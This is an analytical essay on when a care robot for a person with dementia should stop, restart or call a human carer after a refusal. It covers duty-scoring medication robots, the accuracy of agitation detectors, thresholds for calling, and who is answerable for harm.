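At 3:02, after the robot has turned Anna onto her left side and opened the pad, she pushes its arm and shouts. The robot eases her back, lays the blanket over her and withdraws its arms. By 3:04 it has told her that it has stopped and sent the carer a message. The carer, Maria, is helping a man to the toilet and accepts at 3:07. The robot tells Anna that Maria is coming, then stays where it can see her without standing over her.

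Maria arrives at 3:16. She has read that the push came when Anna rolled to the left, so she offers to change the pad herself and rolls Anna to the right. Anna lets her. Maria notes a possible sore hip for the nurse, and the robot closes the task at 3:25. If Anna had refused Maria as well, Maria could have left the pad and asked the robot to alert her again at four. The robot would have closed the task in that case too.

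When Anna is at home, the robot goes through the same states but waits at least 40 minutes for her daughter to arrive. Her daughter can accept the call within a minute, but until she gets there, only the robot could notice a fall. A timeout suited to the care home would expire long before she reached the door. The robot therefore needs one time limit for the answer and another for the arrival. A later section covers what it should do when either runs out.

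### If the robot may restart by itself

Designers could let the robot go directly from stopping back to work once Anna is calm or it has changed its approach. PrioriTouch does roughly this. When a robot reaches across someone to wash the far arm, its forearm may rest on the person's belly and shoulder, and pressing less on one can mean pressing more on the other. The robot therefore ranks its goals of following the washing path and staying under a force limit for each part of the body. It pursues a lower-ranked goal only through movements that don't interfere with the higher-ranked ones.

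The person being washed can complain in ordinary words. Madan and colleagues translate "my stomach hurts a bit" into a small reduction of force on the abdomen. The robot records the complaint and the posture and retracts. It then tries different rankings on a virtual copy of itself and the person in the same posture until one works well, which spares the person a series of uncomfortable attempts. After that it resumes washing by itself. In a separate comparison, ten of 11 volunteers aged 21 to 28 preferred describing their discomfort to stating a change of force in newtons.

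The force limit for each body part comes from a formula:

limit = 0.7 × pain threshold × acceptance ratio

The acceptance ratio comes from a survey of 98 people, many of them with limited mobility or disabilities. A body part's ratio is the number of times respondents chose it as acceptable to touch, divided by the number for the part they chose most often. If they chose a part a tenth as often as the most-chosen part, the robot may use only 7% of the force that would hurt there. Respondents rarely chose the buttocks or genitals, which nobody can avoid touching when changing a continence pad. For Anna, the formula would set limits so low that the robot might stop at nearly every wipe.

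Eight people without visible mobility limitations let the robot wash them in bed. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to a simpler version that dealt first with whichever limit it had exceeded most, and they rated it higher for safety and comfort. This is good evidence for the method among people who wanted the wash to continue. The signals the robot can receive also suit such people. For each body part, a user can ask for much less force, a little less, a little more or much more, but none of these signals means "stop altogether". If the robot treated Anna's push as a complaint about pressure, it would retract and come back more gently. That might be what she needed if the pressure was the trouble, but if her hip hurt or she wanted to sleep, she would refuse again.

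The legal categories that Sarathy and colleagues describe give little support for such a restart. A nurse who takes the blood pressure of a patient who secretly dislikes touch can rely on apparent consent, because she reasonably believes that the patient agrees. That defence fails once she knows about the dislike, and a robot that has just registered a push has that information in its log. The remaining category is constructive consent, which permits a minor act despite an explicit objection, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues call it rare and controversial, and securing an accident scene is very different from changing a person's pad.

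Agreeing to one act doesn't mean agreeing to the next. Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who holds out his arms when the head waiter asks "may I?" He has agreed to let the waiter take his coat, but not to a pat-down. Anna may likewise let the robot fold back the blanket and still refuse everything after that.

Still, there is a case for letting the robot restart on its own. Some stops will have nothing to do with a refusal, as when Anna coughs or her elbow knocks the arm, and calling a carer each time takes the carer away from somebody else. It seems defensible to let the robot ask once more, from a distance, and resume only on a clear invitation such as a "yes". Quiet should not count, because a person too tired to push looks much like a person who has agreed. Even a "yes" from Anna is doubtful, since she may not have understood the question, so a human should hear it.

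### When the call itself overrides someone

Michael and Susan Anderson treat calling a human as a drawback for the patient. They programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind a patient to take a medicine, bring it to him and, if necessary, e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor.

In a later version described by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, the robot has six possible actions: to charge its battery, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify or look for a task. Its perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning", determine how far each action would satisfy or violate seven duties. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative one that it violates it. The robot then uses a learned rule to rank the actions. These are the scores for three of them at one moment:

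| Duty | Remind | Warn | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reminding is the only one of the six actions that honours a commitment, so a reminder seems to be due, and the robot chooses to give one. Warning and notifying have identical scores except on autonomy, where the penalty for notifying is twice as large. This is probably because a patient who is warned that he will be in pain by evening can still say no, whereas a notification tells somebody else about his choice, and that person may have the authority to press him. The Andersons' *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good* describes notifying the overseer too soon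 as a violation of the patient's autonomy, on the assumption that he is a competent adult.

The scores change as the situation does. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, work through a refusal that could do harm. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. Subtracting one from the other, notifying gains two points on harm and loses two on autonomy, and in this case they judge the harm more important. From cases like this, a program learned a rule. The robot may prefer notifying to not notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

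- Notifying does better on harm by at least 1 point.
- Notifying does better on benefit by at least 3 points.
- Notifying does worse by no more than 1 point on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

If a patient refuses a medicine that would only make them a little more comfortable, the robot doesn't notify anyone. Notifying would make no difference to harm, add less than 3 points of benefit and lose 2 points on autonomy, so it meets none of the three conditions. For a more important medicine, the overseer tells the robot beforehand how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that would take. The harm score rises over time until the first condition is met, and the robot then sends its e-mail.

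The robot could apply the same calculation to Anna's pad. At 3:02 the wet pad has done her no harm yet, so if calling Maria takes away 2 points of autonomy, the robot should wait. But if Anna pushed because her hip hurt and would be glad of a nurse, calling takes away no autonomy, the third condition holds, and the robot may call at once. The comparison also holds the other way round, so the rule ranks calling and not calling equally. The decision depends almost entirely on how the designers score the call. The Andersons' own scenario for a future care-home robot makes a similar distinction. When a distressed resident asks for a nurse, the robot goes to find one straight away. When a man in conversation puts off his medicine, it accepts the delay, reminds him again later and explains the harm, and only then tells a nurse.

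In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) scored calls in a similar way for a simulated medication robot. When a resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the pill, the robot can report the missed dose to an off-site care worker at once, log it, or remind the resident again. Physical restraint counts as the worst violation of autonomy. Reporting at once counts as badly as disobeying the resident, and each reminder after the first scores worse than the one before. Logging scores positively, on the assumption that the resident meant to miss the dose. A care worker reads the log several times a week, which may be soon enough for some medicines but is far too late for a wet pad.

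Their robot also has adjustable settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy, wellbeing and risk, and a database of an experienced care practitioner's opinions on particular cases. It may depart from its rules when the settings and the opinions both support it. This flexibility is useful because a resident with a clear mind and a resident like Anna need different treatment. It also means that the same model of robot could respond to the same refusal by calling a carer in one home and only logging it in another.

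The scores used by the Andersons and by Ramanayake and Nallur assume that the person has refused on purpose, which fits the man with the broken hip. Nobody yet knows what Anna has refused, though, and scoring the call to a carer as an act against her would delay the one step by which they could find out.

### Tests with people who refuse

There appears to be no published test in which a robot giving physical care met a real refusal, stopped and called a carer. The nearest work covers parts of that sequence, but not with people who had a reason to refuse. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated the resident in software. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran their approach on a simulated robot and a real one, but its tasks were reminders and notifications, not washing or changing anyone. Gangaraju and colleagues tried their pill robot with healthy adults and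 people who work in dementia care before involving anyone with dementia.

*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) studied physical contact between a robot and older people. All the participants were healthy and knew they could withdraw at any time. This is ethically proper, but it is also why such studies reveal little about refusing care. When a volunteer withdraws, the session ends and she goes home, and nobody has to decide what to do about unfinished care, such as changing a wet pad.

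Researchers could hardly justify provoking refusals in people with advanced dementia to test a robot, but they could test the trigger without letting the robot touch anyone. Sensors would monitor ordinary pad changes by human carers, software would mark each moment when a robot would have stopped, and trained observers would mark the refusals they saw. Comparing the two sets of marks would give a first estimate of missed refusals and false calls. It would not show whether a robot that stops and speaks calms a frightened person or frightens them more.

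## When should the robot call, and how many calls will that produce?

A robot that watches for refusals can miss one and carry on, or it can make a false call, which is a call to a human when the person was not refusing. If Anna stretches in her sleep and the robot takes the movement for a push, Maria walks the length of the building for nothing. Designers can make either error rarer by changing how readily the robot stops, but with the same sensors the other error becomes more common.

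*Monitoring the Mental State of Cooperativeness for Guiding an Elderly Person* (Bell and Asada, 2021) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with software meant to judge whether a person is ready to stand up with a robot's help. A carer who pushes lightly on the person's upper back can feel whether they lean forward or resist, and the software made a similar judgement from the movement of the shoulder. It scored cooperativeness from −1 to +1, with cut-offs at −0.3 and +0.3. Four healthy young adults did 25 trials each, and in each trial a card told them whether to act cooperative, unresponsive or uncooperative.

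| What the volunteer acted | Trials | Judged uncooperative | Judged unresponsive | Judged cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative | 32 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | 24 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| Cooperative | 44 | 2 | 19 | 23 |

If a robot using this software stopped only when it judged the person uncooperative, it would catch 11 of the 32 acted refusals (34%) and stop needlessly in two of the 44 cooperative trials. If it went ahead only when it judged the person cooperative, it would catch all 32 refusals but stop needlessly in 21 of the 44 cooperative trials. These results differ only because the stopping rule changed, and only better sensing would reduce both errors at once.

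### A rule for calling

How readily the robot should call depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the person is refusing, H the harm of carrying on against a refusal, and C the cost of a call. If the robot carries on, it does harm H with probability p and no harm otherwise, so the expected harm is p × H. If it stops and calls, the cost is C whether or not the person was refusing. The robot should therefore call when

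p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/H. If a home judges that carrying on against a refusal is 20 times as bad as a call, the robot should call whenever the chance of a refusal is above 5%.

At that setting, most calls about faint signals will be false, because a signal that means a refusal one time in ten is still worth a call. If a home treats every false call as a malfunction and has the manufacturer eliminate them, the robot will miss more refusals.

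The Andersons' medication robot already weighs the harm of a refusal against the loss of autonomy, but it treats the refusal as certain. The rule here also accounts for uncertainty about whether the person is refusing.

H includes fear, pain, bruises and the wrong of using force on someone. C includes Maria's time, the wait for other residents, and the disturbance to Anna of a second visitor at 3 a.m. People will disagree about these values, and I doubt any measurement could settle how many wasted walks are as bad as one forced pad change. But any designer who picks a threshold also picks a ratio between H and C, so it is better for the home to discuss that ratio openly than to accept a factory setting.

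The rule also helps with silence, which matters only as far as it changes p. Someone who says nothing for hours is about as likely to be silent when she accepts care as when she refuses it, so her silence leaves p unchanged. If a man who usually chats goes quiet after the robot asks to turn him, p rises, and the robot should at least slow down and ask again. Bell and Asada's results are a reason not to read more into a lack of response. Their software judged 59 trials unresponsive, and 21 of those (36%) were in fact uncooperative, barely more than the 32% of all trials. So if someone refused care last night and is silent tonight, p is still high.

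### How well machines recognise refusals

Most detection research on people with dementia looks for agitation, not refusal. Regier, Choi and Gitlin (2019), in *Rejection of Care in Persons with Dementia*, analysed data from 250 people using a standard rating scale that counts rejection of care as agitation. The agitation items fell into four clusters: rejection of care, restlessness, trying to leave, and hiding or hoarding things. An agitation detector may therefore raise an alarm about someone who is pacing happily, but miss someone who quietly refuses care by keeping their mouth shut.

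Bono, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia* that there is currently no robust way to detect agitation. In *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia*, Farina, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 reports of systems that people with dementia had used. The median sample was ten people, and more than half of the reports came from just two projects. One system detected 54% of the episodes that people reported, and in another study 52% of the data were missing.

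The highest accuracies come from Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*. They gave wristbands to ten patients in a Canadian mental health hospital and filmed the common areas. Their best type of program, trained separately on each patient's wristband data, was 90% to 99% accurate at detecting agitation. Another program reached 95% on video.

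The programs would probably do worse than these figures suggest on a new night with the same patient. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets at random, so minutes from a single outburst could end up in both. The video programs worked on 30-second clips, each starting one second after the last, so a test clip could share 29 of its 30 seconds with a training clip. There were also only 20 to 32 minutes of agitation per patient to learn from, against more than nine hours of normal behaviour. The researchers report warning signs at least six minutes before each episode, but they marked those signs by hand from the recordings, knowing when the episode began.

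In *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia*, Abedi, Chu and Khan (2025) studied a larger sample of 56 people living at home, using 2,803 days of readings from motion sensors and devices such as blood-pressure monitors. Their programs predicted whether a person would become agitated in the next six hours. Agitation occurred in only about one in 80 of these periods, which makes some of the usual measures misleading. For example, one program was 98.75% accurate even though it never predicted an episode.

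Another of their programs caught 84% of the episodes and raised an alarm in 12% of the calm periods. Because there were so many calm periods, only about one alarm in 12 was correct. Adding the time of day and whether the person was already agitated produced the best program. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked agitated periods above calm ones, but only 0.43 on a measure that also takes into account how many of its alarms were correct. Chance would have scored about 0.01 on the second measure, so the program did much better than chance, but not well enough for a carer to rush over at every alarm.

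Cameras have a similar problem. Mishra, Ballester and colleagues (2024), in *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras*, filmed nine patients in the hallways of a specialised unit in Toronto. Their software learned what normal activity looks like and flagged five-second clips that looked different. On the three cameras, the version they preferred caught 94%, 84% and 73% of the clips showing behaviour such as hitting or pushing, but it flagged about 30% of the normal clips. On the third camera, one alternative flagged 7% of the normal clips but missed 87% of the risky ones, while another missed 8% of the risky clips but flagged 47% of the normal ones.

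Two research assistants had marked the risky behaviour in the same footage. One marked 305 events and the other 383, and their agreement, after allowing for chance, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect. If trained people disagree this much about hitting and pushing, they will probably disagree more about whether a turned head is a refusal. The measured accuracy of any refusal detector therefore depends on whose judgement its makers count as correct.

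Pain is one cause of refusal that software may help to recognise. PainChek is an app for assessing pain in people who cannot describe it. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the company that makes it, compared the app with an established scale in 103 residents of US nursing homes. The two tools agreed in 93% of cases without pain, but in only 69% of mild and 75% of moderate cases. A robot couldn't match this by itself. According to *Pain in people with dementia*, the app's artificial intelligence reads only the face, and trained staff fill in the other five parts, such as voice and movement. If Anna's face is in the pillow, the robot couldn't read that either.

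Programs that learn one person's habits might do better. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a review of wearable and smart devices, finds promising but preliminary support for this idea. Badawi and colleagues got mixed results. The type of program that worked best for individual patients fell to 85% accuracy when they trained it on all ten patients together, while a different type reached 99%. Learning refusals is also difficult in practice, because a robot can learn how Anna refuses care only from the times she has refused it.

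Unlike a hallway camera, a care robot is touching the person, so it can sense a push directly, and it has a record of which movement came just before. It will probably do much better than the systems above when someone shoves hard against its arm, but nobody has shown that it would for a turned head or a stiffened leg. No published test measures the share of refusals a robot would recognise, so the next calculation uses an assumed figure.

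### Sixty tasks in one night

Assume that the robots in Anna's home carry out 60 care tasks a night, mostly pad changes and turning people in bed. Assume also that residents refuse 10% of these tasks, that the robots detect 90% of the refusals, and that they make a false call in 5% of the tasks that residents don't refuse.

Residents then refuse six tasks and accept 54. The robots detect 5.4 of the six refusals and miss 0.6. They also call Maria during about 5% of the 54 accepted tasks, which adds 2.7 false calls. Maria therefore gets about eight calls a night, a third of them false, and the robots miss a refusal roughly every second night. Over a year, that makes nearly 3,000 calls and about 220 times when a robot continues care that someone has refused.

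The next table changes only the share of tasks that residents refuse.

| Share of tasks refused | Correct calls a night | False calls a night | All calls | Share of calls that are false | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 73% | One in about eight nights |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 33% | One in about two nights |
| 30% | 16.2 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 11% | Nearly two a night |

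The robots are equally good in all three rows, and the number of false calls barely changes, but a carer would experience them very differently. In the first home, nearly three out of four calls are false, so she might reasonably stop hurrying to answer them. In the last home, almost every call is real, but there are 18 of them, which raises the staffing question of whether one person can answer that many. A manufacturer that tested its robot in a home with few refusals could not promise the same mix of calls elsewhere.

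The assumption of 5% false calls is also more demanding than it looks, because it applies to a whole task. A ten-minute pad change contains 120 five-second clips. If the robot judged each clip separately and its errors were independent, it could wrongly flag only about one clip in 2,300 to stay within 5%. Mishra and colleagues' preferred software flagged nearly one normal clip in three. The true requirement is looser, because real errors come in bunches and a robot could wait for two or three suspicious clips in a row. But waiting also means holding on for longer after a real refusal.

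In the same calculation, the robot detects no refusal and carries on without calling in 51.9 tasks a night. It has missed a refusal in 0.6 of these, or about 1.2%. By the rule above, carrying on is acceptable only if the home considers carrying on against a refusal less than about 87 times as bad as a call. A home that considers it worse than that should have a carer present for every task, which defeats the purpose of the robot, or wait for a better detector.

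Residents also differ widely from the average. If a resident refuses half of her pad changes, then with the same detector there is about a 9.5% chance that she is refusing when the robot has noticed nothing. It would make more sense to schedule a human carer for her from the start than to send a robot and wait for it to call.

### A feeding robot that decides when to ask

A robot that calls too often wears people out. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that takes this into account when it decides whether to ask for help. The arm feeds people who cannot feed themselves because of limited mobility. A carrot needs a firm stab at the correct angle, and a slice of banana falls off if the fork goes straight down. The robot can choose between six ways of using the fork, or it can ask the person eating which one to use.

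For each item of food, the robot estimates how likely each of the six methods is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. It then compares a pessimistic estimate for the method that looks best with an optimistic estimate for the one that looks second best. If the second could turn out much better than the first, the robot may be about to make a mistake. The robot asks when

gap > w × predicted workload

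where the gap is the optimistic estimate minus the pessimistic one, and w sets how much the workload counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pessimistic estimate for the best method is 0.40 and the optimistic estimate for the second best is 0.75. The gap is 0.35. With w at 1, the robot asks if it predicts a workload of 0.30 but keeps quiet if it predicts 0.40.

To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study with 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who imitated one-sided paralysis. Participants answered questions from a "robot" every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video, and rated how demanding each question was. The researchers used a linear formula to predict a person's workload from its starting level, the difficulty and type of recent questions, and the distraction. Average workload,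 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for the others.

Nineteen people then tried the real robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. One had multiple sclerosis, and the other 18 had no mobility limitations. The robot that asked selectively had a 26% higher success score than one that never asked, and it raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. It mostly asked about the banana and handled the other two by itself. This is a good result for the problem Banerjee and colleagues set out to solve, but it is weak evidence about people who depend on being fed, since only one took part. That person reported low workload with every version and is used to asking for help all day.

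The more tiring a question is, the fewer questions the robot asks and the more often it fails. In simulations with two test foods, banana and carrot, a robot using a workload formula based on people without limitations asked about 87% of the items and scored 0.67 for success. With the formula based on people with limitations and the therapists, who had found the questions more tiring, it asked about 33% and scored 0.34. Never asking scored 0.29 and always asking scored 0.73. Each average comes from only three runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the direction follows from the rule.

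The people who developed this method suggest extending it to other assistive tasks in which a robot has to balance performance against workload, but later work has not necessarily done so. The robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) halts when the user says "pause" and continues only on "resume". If the user complains of pain, it asks whether to go on more gently or stop, and if the pain persists beyond a set threshold, it stops the task and calls for assistance. None of these responses depends on how busy anyone is. They rely on the user being able to talk, and Anna could not answer the robot's question about going on more gently.

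### Why a busy carer must not mean fewer stops

Banerjee and colleagues proposed their rule for a robot that asks which way to hold a fork, not for one that handles refusals. If their robot wrongly decides not to ask, a piece of banana falls onto the plate. But the rule is attractive for a care home, where the workload it considers would be the carer's, and a manufacturer could easily advertise a robot that "respects your staff's time".

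Applying the rule to refusals would make a busy night more dangerous for Anna, because whether the robot acted on her refusal would depend on how much help other residents needed. Suppose again that the home puts the harm of carrying on against a refusal at 20 and the burden of a call at 1. The robot stops when the chance of a refusal is above 5%. On a bad night Maria is running between rooms, the robot's estimate of her workload rises, and the burden of a call goes up to 10. The robot then stops only when the chance of a refusal is above 50%. If the burden reaches 25, the robot never stops, even if Anna is screaming and the chance of a refusal is 100%, because 1 × 20 is less than 25.

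It would also be hard to see from outside, because fewer calls on busy nights would look like a sign that the robot was working well, and the home's records would show fewer refusals just when staff were most stretched. The simulation also suggests that the residents who struggle most to answer would be worst affected, because a robot that asks less when answering is harder would ask them the fewest questions.

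The robot should be careful about calling because Maria's time belongs to other residents as well. If a call pulls her away from someone who has just fallen, the robot has protected Anna by taking help away from that person. A home that ignores this will end up with exhausted carers who switch the robot off. But these are not reasons for the robot to keep its hands on Anna. The rule above, which I derived for calls, wrongly treated stopping and calling as one act with the same downsides.

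If the robot stops, Anna lies awake for a few minutes, perhaps in a cooler or wetter bed. S is the harm this does her. The robot should stop when p × H > S, and S should not include anything about Maria. Since a pause is much less of a burden than a carer's walk, the threshold for stopping should be lower than the one for calling. The stopping threshold can't be zero, because a robot that lets go at every cough will wake people all night and finish nothing. But it should be the same at 3 a.m. whether the night is quiet or terrible.

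Once the robot has let go and Anna is lying safely, it may consider the carers' workload when deciding how urgently to call and whom. If she is refusing care but is comfortable and covered, the message can wait until Maria has finished with the man down the corridor. If Anna is crying out, trying to climb out of bed or guarding her hip, the robot should interrupt Maria or call a nurse directly. If it noticed only a doubtful movement, it can ask her again from a distance and, if she is in a care home and has a wet pad but healthy skin, wait until Maria's next round to mention it.

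*An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* describes a traffic-light system that sorts its estimates by confidence, so that staff can concentrate on the surest cases and get fewer false alerts. Confidence helps staff decide what to look at, but the urgency of a call should depend on how much harm could follow if nobody comes. The robot may be quite certain that a man is refusing a wash, but he can wait until morning. A faint moan while someone is being turned in bed may be nothing, but it could also mean a broken hip, which can't wait.

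False stops still burden the carer under this scheme, and eight interrupted tasks a night are a lot for one person. A home can reduce that number by giving the robot fewer tasks, buying better sensors, or sending a human from the start to the residents who refuse most often. A manager should make these decisions in advance. The robot should not try to reduce the number of calls at 3:02 by holding on to Anna a little longer because Maria is busy.

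## Who is answerable after the task is handed back?

On the night described earlier, Anna let Maria change her pad by hand. Suppose instead that she refuses Maria too. Another alarm is ringing and Maria has six minutes, so she holds Anna's wrists, changes the pad and leaves. In the morning Anna's daughter sees bruises and asks who is responsible. Maria held Anna's wrists, but the robot's maker chose when it would stop and call a carer, and the home put one carer in charge of 50 residents.

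### What a responder needs before anyone can fairly blame her

In *The responsibility gap*, a paper on machines that learn, Matthias (2004) sets out the usual conditions for responsibility. A person is responsible for an act only if she knows the particular facts, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. A responder therefore needs information about what happened, time to use it, authority to leave the task undone, and a real alternative to force. Authority alone is not enough. If Maria is allowed to leave the pad unchanged but nobody can check on Anna again before morning, Maria has permission to do something she may reasonably think is wrong.

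| What the responder needs | What it means for Maria at 3:16 | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What Anna did when the robot turned her, how long the pad has been wet, the state of her skin, what usually calms her | The maker, through the robot's message, and the home, through its care records |
| Time | Enough minutes to talk to Anna, look for pain and try again slowly | The home, through staffing |
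| Authority | A written rule that she may leave a pad unchanged | The home's manager |
| A real alternative | A warm cloth, a cream that protects the skin, a nurse to ask, a second visit at four | The home, and whoever plans Anna's care |

Maria provides none of these herself. If some are missing, she is less answerable, but still partly so, because she could have let go when Anna screamed. If she had all four and held Anna down to finish her round early, she is fully answerable.

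### Blame for what the carer did not control

Matthias starts from the way people normally divide responsibility for machines. The maker's manual describes what the machine will do, so anyone who operates it accordingly can predict the results and thereby accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

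Machines that keep learning after delivery do not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation, and the operator gave no command that caused it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to fairly take responsibility for it. He calls this the responsibility gap.

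Anna's robot creates no gap in responsibility while its stopping threshold stays fixed. If it continues care after a push that the manual says it will detect, the maker is answerable. If the manual says that the robot misses one refusal in ten and the home uses it anyway, the home shares the responsibility. The operator in this scheme is the home that bought the robot and put it to use, not the carer on shift.

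Suppose the robot has turned tired carers' remarks into a standing rule, the risk described earlier, and after some months no longer stops when Anna pushes. No engineer wrote that behaviour, no manager chose it, and none of the carers meant to make a rule. The maker could have avoided this apparent responsibility gap. Matthias argues that society cannot do without learning machines, because tasks such as planetary exploration and traffic control are too complicated for fixed programs. That argument doesn't cover a robot's response to a clear push. A maker can lock the stopping threshold and let the robot learn other things. If it leaves the threshold open to learning, that is a choice it can answer for. Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

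Another footnote describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. A human expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a place that had such an expert would not need the program. Pause-and-escalate avoids part of this problem, because Maria has to attend only the tasks that the robot interrupts. It does not help with missed refusals, which the earlier calculation put at about 220 a year. Maria gets no call in those cases, which leaves only the home and the maker to answer for them.

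Matthias also describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Anna's daughter, who sees her mother through a dim camera from 40 minutes away, has more control than the technician but much less than someone at the bedside, so she should answer for correspondingly less. The comparison doesn't extend to the loss, because taxpayers can share the cost of a vehicle but can't share Anna's bruises.

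In practice, someone is usually blamed, and it tends to be whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. It protects the technology at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water there was. The operators inferred it wrongly from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

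Elish finds the same pattern in how American regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and machine, so if that interaction leads to a crash, only the pilot can be found at fault. A care-robot maker could similarly define success as stopping within one second of a push and sending a message within two minutes. Anna's robot did both on the night of the bruises, so under that definition an investigation would find fault only with the carer who held her wrists.

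In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish questions whether anybody could have done the driver's job properly, because people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Maria has not been watching a screen, but she too enters a situation that has already gone wrong.

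Maria may not be a crumple zone, because she held Anna's wrists herself and no machine made her, whereas the safety driver failed to prevent something the car did. It seems fairest to divide responsibility between Maria and the home. Maria would answer for how she held Anna and for anything gentler she could have tried in six minutes, and the home would answer for giving her only six minutes. An investigation that starts with Maria's conduct may well go no further, since participants in the vignette experiments held a human nurse more responsible than a robot for the same conduct.

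Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. By the time the story came out, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way to see the error. A bruise in a care home will seldom get that kind of inquiry. The home usually looks into it first, and its own staffing is part of what needs examining.

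### Is a human in the loop enough?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with autonomous weapons but mean their account to cover other machines. They argue that the presence of a human does not amount to control, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on decides very little. They set two conditions for real control, which they call tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame him or her for its effects.

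A system can give the right answer without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies almost perfectly, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A refusal detector that really responded to noise would have the same flaw. It would have stopped for Anna, who shouted, and carried on if she had silently stiffened her legs. The robot's stop at 3:02 therefore doesn't prove much. Only tests with many kinds of refusal can show whether it would also have stopped if she had refused in another way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a commercial setting.

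Tracing means holding someone responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is still answerable for choosing to drink. The manager who approved 60 robot tasks a night with one carer on duty made a similar choice.

Everyone can behave conscientiously and still leave nobody answerable. In the military version of this problem, the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the care home, the engineers know that their detector misses one refusal in ten, but they assume that staff keep an eye on the residents. Maria, a carer, feels responsible for Anna, a resident, but assumes that the robot will call if something is wrong. Nobody has both the knowledge of the robot's limits and the sense of responsibility. A fairly simple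 remedy is for the maker to tell the home how many refusals the robot misses, for the home to tell Maria, and for a named manager to sign for the decision to use the robot.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, operators should also check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. Maria can't test a refusal detector at the start of her shift, but she can ask whether she may leave a pad unchanged and how many calls to expect.

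Human control of this kind does not guarantee decent care. A home that deliberately set its robots to ignore mild refusals would have meaningful control over them and would plainly be to blame.

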